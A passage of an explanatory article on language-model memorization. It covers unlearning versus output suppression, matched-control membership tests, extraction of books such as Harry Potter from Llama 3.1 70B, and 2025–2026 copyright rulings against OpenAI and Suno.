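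The claim that a text was removed from the training data is therefore separate from the claim that the model will not output it. Liu and colleagues call the goal of preventing such output "output suppression", a term they take from *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024), which A. Feder Cooper led and several of them coauthored. Checking that a text was removed requires a definition of what counts as a copy, while checking that it is suppressed requires prompting the model. A developer can also suppress a text without removing it, by blocking outputs that match a list of forbidden texts, although Hans and colleagues point out that such a block can miss near-duplicates too.

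The distinction affects how researchers should score unlearning methods. If a model retrained without the deleted texts still completes 40% of them, a method that reduces completions to zero has gone beyond the ideal of matching that model. A copyright owner may want this, but the model may also have lost text it could legitimately have learned from other sources. A method that leaves completions at 40% may match the retrained model and still disappoint the person who asked for the removal.

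Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye write that researchers typically test unlearning on the exact texts they set out to remove, although models can still reveal the same content when asked for it in a slightly different form. They argue that unlearning methods should act on groups of related texts. This would also target the near-duplicates that let a model reproduce a text after the original is removed.

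The retraining experiment supports them, because with the stricter n-gram filters, which also delete many near-duplicates, the model reproduced almost none of the prose it had previously memorized. Liu and colleagues also say that, apart from the near-duplicates and patterns they had already found, they could not get a model to complete an absent text using natural data alone. The more striking results with altered copies required someone who had the text and deliberately taught it to the model.

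## What completion proves in membership tests and copyright disputes

People who can't inspect a model's training data often argue from its output: the model completes the text, so the text was in the training data. The argument has four steps:

1. Given the beginning of the text, the model produces the ending.
2. The ending is too hard to guess for a model that has only learned the language in general.
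3. The model therefore learned this wording in training.
4. The training data therefore contained this text.

A model can learn a text's wording without training on that exact text, as defined by n-gram overlap at a chosen n. Liu and colleagues deleted every complete copy of certain texts and retrained their models, which still completed the texts because near-duplicates remained. For distinctive prose, completion still supports the weaker conclusion that the model trained on something very close to the text. For alphabets and times tables, it doesn't support even that, because anyone could guess the ending.

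Some of the surviving completions may be even less surprising, because the exact filter removed only text that matched all 50 tokens. The 25 tokens that the model had to produce could remain in the data word for word after a different opening. The n = 20 filter removes these repeats too, and models trained with it could still complete far fewer texts.

### The 2026 objection

In July 2026, Cooper and colleagues objected that the supposed non-members were members all along. Under their distance-based definition, a text *s* is a member if the training data contains any sequence *y* of the same length for which

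d(*y*, *s*) ≤ ε

Here *d* is the distance and ε the tolerance. A deleted text therefore still counts as a member if near-duplicates remain in the training data. If a retrained model completes a passage from the US Constitution, it has memorized the passage from other copies, so on this view the completion is an ordinary case of memorization.

Cooper and colleagues also call it "too strong" to conclude that extraction is unreliable evidence of memorization. How much a completion proves depends on the prompt, the length of the text and how often comparable unseen texts pass the same test. A false alarm under one procedure therefore doesn't show that another procedure, one that keeps false alarms rare, is unreliable. Cooper and colleagues base their objection on their definition and the published examples, not on new experiments with the retrained models.

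Liu and colleagues already concede much of this in the 2025 paper. They report "high overlap" between membership and positive completion tests. They attribute the exceptions to predictable text or the limits of n-gram definitions, and describe many of the surviving texts as "de facto members" under another definition. They conclude only that completion may, in some circumstances, be insufficient evidence of n-gram membership. The objection therefore applies to a broader claim than the one they make, although their title suggests the broader one. Percy Liang is an author of both papers.

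### What remains in dispute

The two papers disagree about whether a better measure of distance would solve the problem. Cooper and colleagues still compare the target with one training sequence at a time, whereas Liu and colleagues blame definitions that ignore what went into constructing the data.

In part of their work on books, Cooper and colleagues accept a difference of up to 5 tokens in a 50-token ending. Suppose someone makes 2,000 copies of a text and replaces each token with probability 1/2. A copy of any 50-token stretch will differ from the original in 25 tokens on average, and the closest of the 2,000 will typically differ in about 13. The stretch is therefore a non-member at ε = 5, yet models in the fine-tuning experiment learned to complete texts from copies like these. Raising ε to 13 would make it a member, but two genealogy pages that differ only in the surname could then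 count as copies of each other.

As with n, neither paper establishes a correct value for ε, and the right choice depends on the question. Testing whether a model was trained on the page about the Ragsdale family requires a small tolerance, while explaining why the model can complete that page requires a larger one. Cooper and colleagues note that memorization research tends to keep the tolerance low, partly because looser measures of similarity make memorization harder to distinguish from generalization.

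### How a matched comparison works

A completion alone leaves the question of predictability to intuition. Cooper and colleagues replace the intuition with a measurement, which they call a matched comparison:

1. Fix the model, the prompts and the way of scoring before looking at any results. The score can be 1 for an exact completion and 0 otherwise, or it can be the probability that the model generates the ending.
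2. Collect N controls, which are texts known not to be in the training data but similar to the tested texts in source, format and length.
3. Score the controls and the tested texts in exactly the same way.
4. For each tested text, calculate

   p = (1 + number of controls scoring at least as high) / (N + 1)

5. Claim memorization only if p is no higher than a false-positive rate chosen in advance.

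If four of 999 controls score at least as high as the tested text, p is 5/1,000, or 0.005. Both numbers in the fraction count the tested text. If it were another unseen text of the same kind as the controls, it would be equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking, so its chance of landing in the top five would be 0.5%.

The number of controls limits how strong a claim can be. With 5,000 controls, p cannot fall below 1/5,001, or about 0.02%. The false-positive rate also applies to each text separately, so a researcher who tests 5,000 unseen texts at a rate of 0.1% should expect about five false alarms.

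Membership tests need no special rule for text that follows a pattern. A model continues "I love you. I love you" whether or not that sequence was in its training data, but control sequences with the same kind of pattern score just as high, so the p-value stays large.

Cooper and colleagues tried the method on OLMo 2 32B, an open model with public training data. They tested 5,000 passages from Wikipedia entries dated between January 2021 and December 2023, when the training data ends. The 5,000 controls came from entries dated 2024. The model received 50 tokens and had to continue with the next 10 or 50 under greedy decoding:

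| Length of ending | Members reproduced | False-positive floor | Floor as a share of members reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 7.54% | 1.84% | about 24% |
| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.04% | about 5% |

The floor is the lowest false-positive rate for an exact completion that the controls can support. At 10 tokens, the model reproduced the endings of about 90 passages that postdate its training data. Researchers who tested only members would have attributed the whole 7.54% to memorization. At 50 tokens, the model reproduced only one control, which contained text from the training data, so the true floor is probably lower.

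The main experiment in the 2025 paper used 25-token endings, which fall between these two lengths, and had no matched controls. Its false-positive rate is therefore unknown, and the OLMo 2 rates can't be used instead because the models, prompts and texts all differ. Some of the 151,598 texts on the original list were presumably predictable rather than memorized. But short endings don't explain why models could still complete so many of the texts after they were removed from the training data, since the share was just as high when Liu and colleagues used 50-token endings.

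Scoring by probability makes the advantage of long endings clearer. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, a 10-token ending counted as memorized only if the model gave it a probability above 0.95. For a 50-token ending, a probability of 9 in a million was enough, because hardly any unseen text scored that high. After subtracting false positives, Cooper and colleagues found memorization in 2.64% of the long endings and 1.06% of the short ones.

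### When good controls are missing

The method needs control texts that are of the same kind as the tested text but were not in the training data, and these can be hard to find. Even a book published after a model's training cutoff may quote older works. *Sunrise on the Reaping*, a 2025 novel in the *Hunger Games* series, repeatedly quotes Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven", which the model almost certainly trained on. Such quotations in the controls raise the threshold, so the test misses real memorization. If the controls are harder to predict than the tested text, the threshold is too low and false claims become more common.

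Sometimes no close match exists. For example, Arthur Conan Doyle's Sherlock Holmes stories are almost certainly all in the training data of any large model, and he can't write new ones. In such cases, Cooper and colleagues suggest using other mysteries or general English prose and qualifying the claim accordingly.

The tolerance ε also affects which controls are valid. For the Ragsdale page, the closest control would be the same template with a surname that never appeared in the data. If ε is large enough to cover the change of surname, the control counts as a member and is invalid. If ε is smaller, the control is valid, but the model would probably complete it too. The test would then give no evidence that the model had memorized the Ragsdale page in particular, since it may have memorized only the template.

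### Membership inference on ordinary text

A completion test finds only the texts that a model can reproduce. Most membership inference methods try to classify every text as in or out of the training data, often by its loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the text. Using loss works poorly for ordinary sentences, even though a model should in principle have a lower loss on text it trained on.

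Nik Khah (2026), in *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded*, used two families of models with public training data, OLMo-2 and Pythia, and counted how often each test sentence appeared in that data. The sentences were 10 to 16 words long and came from the middle of six classic novels. For OLMo-2 1B, the loss separated members from non-members with an AUC of 0.60, where 0.5 is guessing. More copies didn't help:

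| Exact copies in the training data | AUC |
|---|---|
| 1 to 9 | 0.66 |
| 10 to 99 | 0.59 |
| 100 to 999 | 0.57 |
| Famous lines, median 1,192 | 0.83 |

The differences among the first three rows are within the margin of error, so the signal is flat from 1 to 1,000 copies. The last row is based on only 12 lines.

Near-duplicates complicate this study too. Most of its non-members were sentences from the same novels with one word changed, so they would count as members if one word were allowed to differ. A model that had learned the original would find most of the altered sentence easy to predict, which could make members and non-members harder to tell apart. In a second comparison, which avoids this problem, Nik Khah gave the same sentence to a model from each family and checked whether the model whose training data contained more copies had the lower loss. The relationship was barely detectable,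 with a rank correlation of about −0.08 for the 7-billion-parameter pair, where −1 would be perfect.

The choice of controls had a larger effect. With the same model and the same famous lines as members, using newly composed prose instead of the altered sentences as controls raised the AUC from 0.83 to 0.94.

Methods that use only a model's output have similar trouble. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage*, Hallinan, Jung and colleagues (2025) give a model the start of a document, sample several continuations and measure how much of the real continuation appears in them as matching runs of words. On WikiMIA, a benchmark of Wikipedia articles, this method scored 0.62 to 0.64 for versions of GPT-3.5, compared with about 0.55 for an earlier output-only method. It worked less well on GPT-4o and other newer models.

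Even the modest scores may be too high. The members in WikiMIA date from before 2017 and the non-members from after 2023, so a method can do well by picking up differences in period or topic. Hallinan and colleagues acknowledged this and built a harder benchmark from old and new versions of the same articles. They required a minimum edit distance between the versions because a "non-member" could otherwise be nearly identical to the member.

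These results mean that when a model can't reproduce a text, as is the case for most texts, its behavior reveals little about whether it trained on that text. They don't weaken the evidence from a long, distinctive completion.

### Three questions in a copyright dispute

Copyright disputes raise three questions that a completion can seem to answer all at once:

- Did the developer copy the work for training?
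- Can the model output the work?
- Would removing the work from the training data stop that output?

The same prompting method can extract one book from a model's training data and fail to extract another. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026) describes prompting Meta's Llama 3.1 70B with a short snippet from the opening of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. The model generated a near-exact copy of the whole 304-page book, with a 99.2% match. The same procedure produced no near-verbatim text from Richard Kadrey's *Sandman Slim*, although that book was also in the training data.

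A model can also memorize far more text than anyone could get it to output. Cooper and colleagues compared four books in Llama's training data with later books by the same authors. They found evidence that Llama 3.1 70B had memorized 31.3% of *We Were Eight Years in Power*, 53.3% of *The Hunger Games* and 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but almost nothing of *Killer Instinct*. Only 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* was likely to come out word for word within 100,000 attempts. Passages at the highest of the four thresholds would take about 3 × 10²¹ attempts to produce.

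A developer could cite the 2025 finding to argue that a completion doesn't prove it trained on the plaintiff's work. That is true of any particular copy, because the model may have learned a newspaper's sentences from other websites that quoted them. But the finding doesn't support a claim that the model invented the wording, since Liu and colleagues found no such case. A passage learned from quotations is still in the author's words, and scattered quotations are a poor explanation for a model reproducing a whole novel in order. Lemley and Cooper also point out that copyright infringement doesn't require an identical copy, so a changed comma that prevents an n-gram match may make no difference in court.

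An author could also rightly cite the same finding to argue that the lack of an exact match in the training data doesn't clear the developer. Near-duplicates may remain, and the fine-tuning experiment shows that someone could even hide a text in altered copies. The experiment is not evidence that a particular developer did so.

The author could then argue that deleting a book won't stop a model from reproducing it. The 40% figure only weakly supports this, because it describes texts that a model had already memorized, many of them templates and stock definitions. Passages from most novels have far fewer near-duplicates. The argument is stronger for a book that people quote widely online.

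Weak measurements of memorization can also end up in court cases. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, reports that current and prospective plaintiffs had asked about citing a paper called *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*. Its headline result is that fine-tuned commercial models can reproduce up to 85–90% of a book. That figure counts every match of five words, whereas the usual minimum for extraction is 50 tokens, or about 37 words. The prompts also contained detailed summaries of the passages, and the researchers ran no controls on unseen books. Cooper accepts that the paper also contains genuine extractions, some hundreds of words long. But even these don't show whether people could use the output instead of buying the book, which is a separate question in copyright law.

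### Court rulings on memorization

Courts have begun to decide whether a model that has memorized a work is itself a copy of it. In November 2025, the Munich Regional Court ruled for GEMA, a German music rights organization, against OpenAI. According to Lemley and Cooper, the court found that ChatGPT incorporated a copy of copyrighted song lyrics. The High Court in London reached the opposite result for the image model Stable Diffusion in a case brought by the picture agency Getty Images. US courts had not yet faced the question when Lemley and Cooper wrote.

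GEMA won again in Munich on 31 July 2026, against Suno, a US company whose models generate music. Rath's *Klage der Gema* (2026) reports that the case concerned six songs and that Suno owes damages. According to *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026), in the British journalists' union newsletter the Freelance, the court found infringement in the training, in the model itself, in offering the model to the public and in its outputs. It held that the model contains a copy because it can output the original, and compared this to a JPEG or MP3 file, which also stores an imperfect version.

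On that reasoning, deleting a work from the training data might not protect a developer. If the retrained model still produced the song, it would presumably still contain a copy, whichever recording or transcription it had learned from. The Suno case didn't raise this problem because the company had taken the songs from YouTube.

Lemley and Cooper expect US courts to find that a model contains a copy of a work only if the work is easy to extract. (Lemley, a Stanford law professor, has represented AI companies in some of these cases, but had no clients as of July 2026.) By that standard, Llama 3.1 70B would contain a copy of the first *Harry Potter* book, but probably not of the parts of *The Da Vinci Code* that no realistic number of attempts would produce. A model produces a lingering sequence on its first attempt from a 25-token prompt, so the sequence could meet this standard even though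 the developer had deleted every exact copy from the training data.
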